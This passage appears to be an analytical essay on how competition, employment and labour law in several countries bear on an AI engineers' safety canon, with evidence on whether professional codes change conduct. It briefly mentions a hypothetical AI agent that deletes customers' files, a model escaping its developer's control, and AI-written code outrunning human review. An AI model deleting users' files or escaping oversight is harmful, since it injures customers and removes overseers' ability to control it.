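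British law now makes the same distinction between object and effect as Article 101 and sets the same four conditions for exemption. Since Britain left the EU, its courts must generally follow principles that the Court of Justice laid down before the end of 2020, but later rulings do not bind them. *Wouters*, *Meca-Medina* and *OTOC* therefore still apply, while the limit announced in December 2023 does not apply automatically. An engineer defending a ban could rely on the 2017 Bulgarian ruling that Weatherill quotes, and argue that the public-interest defence remains available in Britain even for a restriction by object. But a judge might well prefer the newer European position.

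British competition law can prohibit safety rules that exclude rival assessors. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks, required contractors to prove their competence through a single assurance scheme. A competing provider, Achilles, sued, and in 2019 the Competition Appeal Tribunal found the requirement unlawful because Network Rail could have accepted other schemes and kept its safety standards. As in *OTOC*, the objection was not to the safety standard itself.

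In its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, said that for agreements to combat climate change it would consider the benefits to all British consumers, not only to those who buy the product. It justified this by the exceptional scale of the threat. Engineers could ask the CMA to treat catastrophic AI risk in the same way, but the existing guidance allows this only for climate change.

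### Authorisation in Australia

Australia still has the kind of advance approval that the EU abolished. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can authorise an agreement that might otherwise break competition law, including one between competitors to restrict output, if the likely public benefit outweighs the likely harm. "Public benefit" covers anything of value to the community, so the people who benefit do not have to be customers.

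An applicant explains the proposed conduct and its effects. The ACCC then publishes the application, invites objections and issues a draft decision. It normally has six months to decide. It can attach conditions and usually sets an end date, and anyone with a sufficient interest can ask a tribunal to review the result. While an authorisation lasts, it also protects against private lawsuits under the competition provisions it covers, which an American business review letter cannot do.

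The code of Medicines Australia, a pharmaceutical trade association, shows how this works. Member companies agreed to restrict gifts, hospitality and some kinds of advertising to doctors, and could be fined for breaking the rules. They gave up ways of competing for prescriptions, but patients and taxpayers stood to gain if doctors chose medicines on their merits. In 2006 the ACCC authorised an edition of the code on the stricter condition that companies publish details of the hospitality they provided at educational events. The association challenged the condition, and in 2007 the tribunal kept it with some changes.

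A body of AI engineers could apply in the same way for authorisation of a ban on building models that fail a weapons test. It could present its evidence of catastrophic risk directly, without recasting it as a benefit to buyers. The ACCC could require independent members on the body's committees, publication of the tests, or a cheaper procedure for small developers.

### Where a safety canon has the best chance

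Australia's legal test is the most favourable. The table applies each system's test to the ban in the Article 101(3) example.

| System | Benefit that counts | Loss to buyers | Could the ban pass on this point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, under the engineers' precedent | 0 | 50 | No |
| EU, under Article 101(3) | 30 | 50 | No |
| Britain, under the ordinary approach | 30 | 50 | No |
| Britain, if the CMA extended its climate approach to AI | 60 | 50 | Yes |
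| Australia, with authorisation | 60 | 50 | Yes |

The table leaves out *Wouters* because that defence does not involve weighing gains and losses in this way. For a testing duty, *Wouters* makes the EU and Britain nearly as attractive as Australia, and the engineers would not have to wait for a regulator's permission. For a ban on building, especially if developers support the ban, authorisation is much safer than relying on *Wouters*.

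An Australian authorisation protects the canon only from Australian law, so the leading American developers would still face American plaintiffs and the European Commission. Abroad, it would be useful mainly as evidence, because a regulator would have heard the objections, tested the estimates of cost and risk, and published its reasons. If engineers want one canon for every country, they should begin with the testing duty and seek authorisation for a refusal to build only in countries where a regulator can grant it.

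## Engineers as employees: refusing, reporting and organising

A canon that complies with competition law in every country can still fail inside a company, because the engineer's employer never agreed to it. Most AI engineers are salaried, and most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason or none. A professional body that tells its members to refuse unsafe work cannot reinstate those who are dismissed for refusing.

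### What a code adds to a wrongful-dismissal claim

In the 1970s Grace Pierce, a doctor, supervised drug research at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey. Her team was developing a liquid diarrhoea treatment, partly for infants, that contained a lot of saccharin, a sweetener some researchers suspected of causing cancer. The whole team at first thought the formula unsuitable. When management decided to go ahead, Pierce alone refused to continue, citing the Hippocratic oath. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued.

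In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that employers may not dismiss people for reasons contrary to "a clear mandate of public policy". It said a professional code can sometimes express such a policy, and that professionals may have to refuse an order that would breach their code. A code that served only the profession's interests would probably not qualify.

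Pierce still lost. She had not argued that the research would break a law or amount to malpractice, and the company could not test the drug on people without government permission. The court thought the oath too general to forbid research on an ingredient that scientists were still debating. It feared chaos if each researcher could halt a project for reasons of conscience.

An AI engineer who relied on a duty to "avoid harm" would probably lose for the same reason. A canon that specified a test and a pass mark would give a court something definite to enforce. It would also help if the canon protected the public, although that purpose matters little in an antitrust case.

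The *Pierce* rule is less useful in California, where several leading developers are based. Courts there require the public policy to come from a constitution, statute or regulation, so a private code is not enough. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998), an inspector lost his job after complaining that his employer was shipping aircraft parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court let him sue because federal regulations on aircraft safety supported his complaint. An engineer who objected to shipping an AI model that had failed testing would need to point to a similar law.

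In *Wieder v. Skala* (1992), New York's highest court let a lawyer sue his firm for breach of contract after it dismissed him for insisting on reporting a colleague's misconduct, as the profession's rules required. The court reasoned that he and the firm were practising law together under the same rules, and that he could have lost his licence by staying silent. In *Horn v. New York Times* (2003), it rejected a similar claim from a doctor in the newspaper's medical department, who said she had lost her job for refusing to disclose employees' medical records without their consent. Unlike the law firm, the newspaper was not in the business of its employee's profession. AI developers are in the business of engineering, so in that respect their engineers are closer to the lawyer in *Wieder*, but unlike him they have no licence to lose.

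### Reporting a danger

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) describes an open letter in which more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for better whistleblower protection. They pointed out that the usual laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

California partly closed that gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. The law forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, a weapon,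 a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who builds the model may fall outside it. It protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not reports to journalists, engineers at other companies or a professional body. Members who followed a canon telling them to send hazard reports to the professional body could therefore lose their legal protection. It would be safer for the canon to name the attorney general and federal authorities instead.

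General employment law sometimes protects refusal as well. Another California statute forbids employers to punish anyone for refusing to take part in an activity that would break a law or regulation. New York's labour law goes further and also protects employees who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if it is legal. An engineer who refuses to release a dangerous model may get more protection from that statute than from any ethics code.

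There is no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities and violations, but by early December 2026 it had not been widely reported as enacted.

### Acting with colleagues

Engineers who act together have separate protection under Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, which gives employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". Employers may not dismiss employees for exercising this right, even if they have no union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962), the Supreme Court protected seven machinists who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop.

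The machinists were cold themselves, whereas an engineer who refuses to release a dangerous model is usually worried about other people. The Supreme Court has said that section 7 may not protect conduct that is "purely political" or too remote from employees' concerns as employees. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, denied protection to two nursing-home workers who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline, because they were acting for the residents, not themselves. Engineers would have a stronger claim to protection if they also objected to something that affects their own work, such as personal liability for a release or pressure to falsify test results.

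Legal protection also depends on how employees refuse. They may strike, though an employer can hire permanent replacements for those who strike over pay or conditions. But the Board does not protect partial strikes, in which employees stay at work and draw their pay but refuse certain tasks. Members following a safety canon would refuse work in more or less this way.

A union contract could solve this problem. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), a driver acting alone refused to drive a truck because he believed its brakes were faulty. His union's contract said that drivers need not operate unsafe vehicles. The Supreme Court held that invoking the contract was concerted activity, since the right belonged to all the drivers. If AI engineers negotiated a clause letting anyone refuse to work on a model that had failed a named test, a single engineer could invoke it in the same way. A professional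 code that the employer had not signed would not have that effect.

The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others on the employer's behalf. It also excludes managers who make company policy. Professional employees are covered, but a senior researcher who runs a team may not be, and a chief scientist almost certainly is not. The people best placed to stop a release therefore tend to have the least protection under the Act.

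### The labour exemption from antitrust law

In the early years of the Sherman Act, employers used it against workers who organised. According to the FTC's January 2025 *Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity by Workers*, twelve of the first thirteen successful antitrust suits were against unions. Congress responded in 1914 with the Clayton Act. Section 6 declares that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce" and that antitrust law does not forbid labour organisations. Section 20 bars injunctions against strikes and similar conduct in disputes over terms or conditions of employment. Courts read both sections narrowly, so in 1932 Congress passed the Norris-LaGuardia Act, which defines a labour dispute broadly. The Supreme Court reads the statutes together as protecting against antitrust liability as well as injunctions.

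The First Circuit appeals court set out the conditions in a 2022 case about jockeys, *Confederación Hípica de Puerto Rico v. Confederación de Jinetes Puertorriqueños*. Thirty-seven jockeys had refused to race for three days in a dispute that included their fee of $20 a race, about a fifth of what jockeys earned on the mainland. A trial judge called this a group boycott and awarded nearly $1.2 million in damages. The appeals court reversed the decision. As FindLaw's *Confederación Hípica de Puerto Rico, Inc. v. Confederación de Jinetes Puertorriqueños, Inc* records, the exemption applies if:

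1. a genuine labour organisation is acting;
2. its conduct arises from a labour dispute;
3. it does not combine with groups outside labour; and
4. it acts in its own self-interest.

Courts have usually denied the exemption to independent contractors, seeing them as businesses that sell a product or service. In 1942 the Supreme Court refused it to fishermen in a dispute over the sale of their catch, and the next year to doctors in private practice who were trying to stop a prepaid health plan. But the First Circuit held that the key question is whether the dispute concerns pay for labour, and that contractor status alone does not decide the matter. The FTC agreed in a statement that extended the principle to working conditions, though the statement does not bind private plaintiffs. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) objected that the FTC should not have issued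 it days before a change of president. A critic wrote in the Federalist Society's *Parting Shots* that the FTC's statement contradicted about a century of case law. Self-employed AI consultants should not count on the exemption. *Avenues for Gig Worker Collective Action After Jinetes* points out that contractors also have no rights under the National Labor Relations Act.

Salaried engineers clearly count as workers, but it is less clear whether their refusal to build a product is a dispute over working conditions. Their best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals, Inc. v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1982). Dockworkers had refused to load fertiliser chemicals bound for Soviet ports after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The employer argued that this was a political protest, but the Court held that, whatever the dockworkers' motive,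 a dispute over whether a contract let the union refuse certain work plainly concerned terms of employment.

The Supreme Court said in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981) that decisions about "product type and design" have only an indirect effect on employment. That case concerned what employers must discuss with unions, not antitrust law, but a plaintiff would cite it against the engineers. The engineers' demand should therefore be about their own duties, such as "Members need not work on a model that has failed this test", because that sounds like a working condition. Demanding that the company not release the model sounds like an attempt to run the business.

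The fourth condition is hard to reconcile with O'Keefe's defence of a safety canon, which relies partly on the engineers having no financial interest in it. To claim the labour exemption, the engineers would have to show that the canon serves their interests as workers. They could perhaps say that it protects them from blame and from having to choose between their job and their conscience, neither of which earns them money. But a body that used both arguments, in different courts, would have to explain how its members could be both selfless and self-interested.

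A refusal may also fall outside antitrust law even without the exemption. The importer sued when the same dockworkers' union refused to unload Russian timber. In *Allied International, Inc. v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1981), the First Circuit held that the refusal was not a restraint of trade under antitrust law, because it was wholly political and the union had not combined with outside business interests, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's report of the case. But the court also held that the union had organised an unlawful secondary boycott, in which a union pressures one business to stop dealing with another. The union said it only wanted to spare its members' consciences, but the court inferred its aim from the refusal's inevitable result. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 1982 and found no exception for political boycotts.

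Engineers who refuse to finish their own employer's model are in a dispute with that employer. If engineers at a cloud company acted through a union and refused to run another developer's model, they would look much more like the dockworkers.

### Two letters, and what their signatories promised

Engineers can also ask the government to act, which is much safer than refusing to work. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt lorry companies. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid attempts to influence legislation, even by competitors who want to harm a rival. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to the lobbying of public officials. The resulting Noerr-Pennington doctrine does not cover sham petitions, which are filed to burden a competitor with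 the process rather than to win the result. It also does not cover boycotts meant to put pressure on the government, so it did not protect the Washington trial lawyers.

The July petition, "Pacing the Frontier", fits the doctrine well because it asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI. It did not ask any company to slow down at the time (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and its signatories did not promise to refuse any work. Nor did they agree on what the tools should be. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes one signatory who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, and another, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who would prefer the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government intervenes.

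The protection for petitioning might not cover the approach Schulman prefers, because companies that designed a slowdown among themselves would no longer be petitioning anyone. One OpenAI signatory said that a slowdown "comes with a host of eg antitrust issues", according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The consumers in *Buist* cannot win damages for the petition itself, but they may still be able to show it to a jury, because *Pennington* allows a judge to admit lobbying as evidence of the purpose behind other conduct.

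The other letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", was addressed to employers. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed by the time Axios published *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and the number later approached a thousand. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* quotes their request that the two companies' leaders "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands. The signatories did not say they would stop work if the companies gave in.

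The employees who signed the letter were free to make their request, but the companies could not have done exactly what they asked without legal risk. If Google and OpenAI had agreed to turn down the Pentagon's terms, a plaintiff could have called it a group boycott of a customer. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes the letter's claim that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Sharing positions among employees is not an agreement between their employers, though it could help to prove one if executives used it to coordinate. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, which each company could lawfully do on its own.

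A promise to refuse work would have differed from signing either letter. It might qualify for the labour exemption, or resemble the politically motivated boycott that the Eighth Circuit protected in *State of Missouri v. National Organization for Women Inc* (OpenJurist), whose participants did not compete with the businesses they hurt. Engineers do not compete with their employers' customers, but they do compete with one another for jobs. The promise also might not have stopped much work. Signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's on the petition's first day, according to figures quoted by thezvi, though they included many senior researchers.

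The riskiest way to enforce a canon would be for employers to agree to hire only members of the professional body. Engineers outside it would lose access to most of the best jobs, and the labour exemption would not protect the agreement. In *Allen Bradley Co. v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), an electricians' union in New York joined with local manufacturers and contractors to shut out equipment made elsewhere. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a union violates the Sherman Act when it combines with businesses to restrain competition, even if its members only want good jobs and wages.

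If the professional body became a union, federal labour law would forbid employers to control or fund it, and would generally forbid them to require membership before hiring someone. To get the labour exemption, the body would therefore have to give up company money and compulsory membership, the two things that would make it most powerful. Each employer could still decide separately to prefer engineers with a particular credential from an ordinary professional body.

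### A model that fails its test

Suppose a company's internal policy requires a test of whether an AI agent deletes customers' files, though no law does. A new model fails the test, and a manager tells an engineer to approve the release anyway.

Without a code, the engineer can object and look for colleagues who agree, but the company can usually dismiss someone who refuses alone. A New York engineer might argue that the agent endangers public health or safety, which would be plausible if the customers were hospitals but much less so if they were advertising agencies.

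Suppose the engineer belongs to a professional body whose canon forbids members to approve a model that fails this test and requires them to notify their employer and withdraw. In New Jersey, the engineer has a reasonable claim under *Pierce*, because the canon is specific and protects people outside the profession. In California, the claim probably fails because no statute supports it. The canon also helps the engineer show the manager that the objection is not a personal whim, and a colleague who takes over the task will face the same rule.

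A licence would strengthen an engineer's legal position more than a code would. If the law lets only licensed engineers approve releases, and forbids them to approve a model that has failed, a manager who orders an engineer to approve one is ordering them to break the law. California's statute on refusals would then apply, and a New York engineer could cite *Wieder*. The engineer's livelihood would also be at stake, so a joint refusal would look more like a dispute over working conditions.

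The following figures are invented to show how this might affect the engineer's decision. Dismissal would cost the engineer $500,000 in pay and shares, all of which a successful claim would recover. Approving the failed model would carry a one-in-ten risk of losing the licence, which would cost $3 million.

| | No code | Code | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a claim after dismissal | 10% | 30% | 80% |
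| Expected cost of refusing, if dismissal is certain | $450,000 | $350,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected cost of approving | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |

With a code alone, refusing still costs the engineer far more than approving. The code would need to carry a penalty worth more than $350,000 to reverse that. With the licence, approving costs more than refusing.

The result would be different again if the test had measured whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, and a large developer in California had promised in its published safety framework not to release a model that failed. California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The engineer could therefore refuse to take part in a violation and, if their job included managing such risks, report it to the attorney general. They would not need a code or a licence to do either.

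## Whether professional codes change conduct

A safety canon can survive every legal challenge and still have no effect if engineers ignore it. The most direct evidence on whether they would ignore it comes from an experiment with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

### Software developers and the ACM code

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer and said how they would act in 11 situations, most of them based on dilemmas that programmers had described in an online forum. The researchers told about half the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told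 the rest that it rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals.

One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner whenever it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 (43%) said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38%). With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the code's effect on the share willing to write it runs from a decrease of about 13 percentage points to an increase of 24. The experiment gives no sign that the code helped, but it cannot rule out a modest benefit.

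The participants only said what they would do, and nobody risked a job or a membership by choosing badly. The result is evidence that reading a code does little to change people's minds, but it isn't evidence about enforced codes. McNamara and colleagues also cite six earlier studies in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no significant effect.

Knowing about a real scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case said they would write the software, but 12 of the other 44 said they would. The researchers did not control which students knew about the case, so perhaps more conscientious students were more likely to follow the news. Still, a professional body could teach its members about past accidents cheaply and with almost no antitrust risk.

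There is less direct evidence about AI engineers. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the ACM result to AI, cites several other studies suggesting that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions, and notes a lack of practical tools for applying ethical principles. In a 2023 study, David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. Many of the engineers had serious concerns but could not resolve them, because they feared for their jobs or their employers had other incentives. The study did not test a professional code, but it suggests that engineers often lack the power to act on their principles. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) similarly treats whether to build a tool at all as a question of business ethics that an individual developer cannot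 settle.

### Responsible Care without penalties

If companies make the important decisions, a code might work better when companies adopt it. The American chemical industry tried this with Responsible Care, which its trade association created in 1989 after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents had damaged the industry's reputation. The programme contained more than 100 management practices, and every member had to adopt it.

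In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using government data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

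For example, suppose a plant emits 130 units when similar plants emit 100. The next year it emits 120, but similar plants emit only 80. The plant has cut its emissions by 10 units, yet its excess over similar plants has grown from 30 to 40. A company could therefore report progress under Responsible Care while falling further behind similar companies.

King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme, and that membership did not make them improve faster. In some of their statistical models, members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was not statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence that the programme did harm is weak. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, but the members' rate of improvement did not rise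 after the programme began.

The programme's design probably explains much of this. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, and the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A heavy polluter could therefore improve its reputation by joining while changing very little.

The programme covered more than emissions. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found that it had reduced accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds, but that members polluted more than comparable companies. Members may have followed the parts of the code that also protected them, since an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, a canon against catastrophic AI risk might be less effective, because most of the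 harm from a catastrophe would also fall on outsiders.

By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the association's spokesman on a new management system and a compulsory security programme that third parties would verify.

### Monitoring patients under anaesthesia

Anaesthetists had more success with a short list of specific rules. In the early 1980s they were among the most expensive doctors to insure, because a brief lapse could kill a healthy patient or cause permanent brain damage. In 1985 Harvard's nine teaching hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring patients during surgery. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and use an alarm that sounded if the breathing system disconnected. The American Society of Anesthesiologists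 adopted national standards the next year. It later added the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures the oxygen in a patient's blood.

John Eichhorn, who helped write the Harvard standards, reviewed about a million operations on relatively healthy patients. Before the standards, anaesthesia caused 10 serious accidents in 757,000 operations, or 1.3 per 100,000. Afterwards it caused one accident in 244,000 operations, or 0.4 per 100,000. Insurers began to offer discounts to anaesthetists who used the new monitors. In 2005 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that anaesthetists were paying less for malpractice insurance, after inflation, than they had 20 years earlier.

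The fall in accidents was large, but it is based on only 11 cases. If those accidents had happened at random with no change in risk, there would be about a 21% chance of seeing one or none in the later period. Training, drugs and equipment were improving at the same time. A study of American malpractice claims found that the share involving death or brain damage had been falling since the 1970s, and that the new monitors did not seem to explain the decline.

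A Danish trial randomly assigned 20,802 patients to surgery with or without a pulse oximeter. The device revealed many more cases of low oxygen but did not significantly reduce complications or deaths. The trial was too small to show whether oximeters prevent the rarest accidents, since at Harvard's earlier rate fewer than one would be expected among its patients.

The number of lives the standards saved therefore remains uncertain. Their effect on conduct is clearer, because monitoring that had been optional became routine in American operating theatres within a few years. Doctors had good reasons to comply, since following the rules was cheap compared with a lawsuit and protected them as well as their patients. A doctor who ignored the rules would also have had trouble explaining why in court.

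### What makes a code work

King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute had fewer companies to watch, and regulation limited competition among them. It could also report a bad plant to the government, which it did twice. In one case the government ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but do not compete with it. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King adds that successful programmes also have a forum for revising their rules.

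The table compares the chemical and medical schemes with a canon that a voluntary society of AI engineers might adopt today.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Anaesthesia standards | AI safety canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable rules | Companies set their own targets | Specific checks at fixed intervals | No agreed test for the worst risks |
| Inspection | Companies graded themselves | Colleagues and patient records could reveal a breach | Developers decide what outsiders see |
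| Penalties | Expulsion threatened but never used | Lawsuits and dearer insurance | Expulsion from a society few employers require |
| Outside backing | Little at first | Insurers and courts | Little, except where a law or contract adopts the rule |
| Coverage | About a third of chemical plants | Most American anaesthetists | Uncertain, especially abroad |

The small number of frontier developers should help, because a professional body could inspect five companies much more easily than 1,500, and each company would notice if another stopped cooperating. But frontier developers compete far more intensely than nuclear plants did, so each has more to gain by rushing, as in the two-developer game.

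Developers abroad and open-weight developers are difficult for a code to cover. If developers' risks are independent, a code can still help without covering everyone, so Brookings is too pessimistic when it warns that a voluntary code is only as good as its weakest link. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, so the expected number of accidents is 0.10. If a code cuts the risk to 0.5% at four of them, the expected number falls to 0.04, even if the fifth changes nothing. The benefit disappears, however, if the fifth takes over the dangerous work that the others refuse and its risk rises to 8%. A code that forbids dangerous work therefore needs much wider coverage than one that makes the work safer.

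Secrecy is a serious obstacle even when a company invites inspectors in. The evaluator METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is sensible, and competition law also discourages rivals from sharing such details. But a professional body could not easily discipline an engineer on evidence it was not allowed to see.

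The inspectors' position may be weak. Karpf compares evaluators who work inside a developer without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The comparison is harsh on evaluators who have published unwelcome findings, but a company that can end an inspector's access at any time has an advantage over that inspector that the nuclear companies did not have over their regulator.

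### Engineers' duties when AI writes the code

An ethics code applies to people, but people now write only a small part of the software at leading AI laboratories. By September 2026, AI was making 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). Only 11.9% of requests to merge changes were fully autonomous, meaning the AI needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the work or rewrote parts of it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded in October that humans remained involved and that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's overall research.

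That may be changing quickly. In late November, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

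The 88.1% figure is also weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked the code. An engineer who typed "try again" three times would count as involved, but one who gave a single instruction and then read every line would not. Engineers might easily satisfy a canon that required only human involvement without making anything safer.

Scientists at an international meeting in 2024 called for a ban on AI improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that nobody has settled what would make such approval meaningful. At a minimum, the engineer would need enough time to understand the change and the power to reject it. An engineer who can properly review 20 changes a day but receives 200 must either skip 180 of them or give each a tenth of the time.

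A duty to review every change will become harder to keep as AI writes more code. A duty that covers only a few large decisions would stay practical for longer. An engineer could be responsible for deciding which computers an AI agent may access, whether to begin a major training run, and whether a model's test results justify releasing it. People still make these decisions, and each leaves a record that someone else can check. A company could also program its systems to block a release until the required tests have passed. This would also constrain AI agents, which a professional body cannot expel.

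Automation also weakens an engineer's refusal to work on an unsafe system. An employer that once had to find a willing engineer to finish the system may soon be able to give the job to an AI agent, so the work might continue even if every member of the professional body obeyed the canon. Refusal would still matter where a law, an insurer or a customer required a qualified person's signature, which an AI agent could not provide.

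### Stronger enforcement and greater legal risk

The legal cases also contain some evidence about whether codes work. The eye surgeons' academy won partly because its advice had not stopped surgeons from operating. The American Medical Association lost after its boycott of chiropractors had changed conduct across the country.

A code for AI engineers faces the same trade-off between changing conduct and avoiding antitrust liability. A code that nobody enforces will rarely restrain trade, but it may have no more effect than the ACM code had in the experiment. If the professional body expels offenders and employers hire only members, engineers will take the code seriously, but the body is also more likely to face an antitrust suit. King and Lenox say that antitrust law was part of the reason the chemical association had so little control over its members.

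The anaesthetists partly escaped this trade-off because most of the pressure to comply came from outside the profession. The profession published what good practice required, each insurer could set its own prices, and patients could sue, so doctors did not have to boycott a colleague. AI engineers could do the same by publishing a test and letting insurers, customers and courts decide separately how much weight to give it. They could also report a dangerous system to a public authority, as the nuclear institute did, instead of punishing its developer themselves.

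Outside pressure of this kind works best when compliance is cheap. Suppose a developer pays $20 million a year for liability insurance, and its insurer offers a 20% discount to companies that pass a safety test costing $1 million. Passing would save the developer $4 million, or $3 million after the cost of the test, so it has a reason to take the test even without a threat of punishment. But if the model fails and each month of repairs costs $100 million in lost sales, the discount covers little more than a day of delay. The developer would then wait only if a law required it to, or if customers or the threat of lawsuits made an early release more expensive than the delay.
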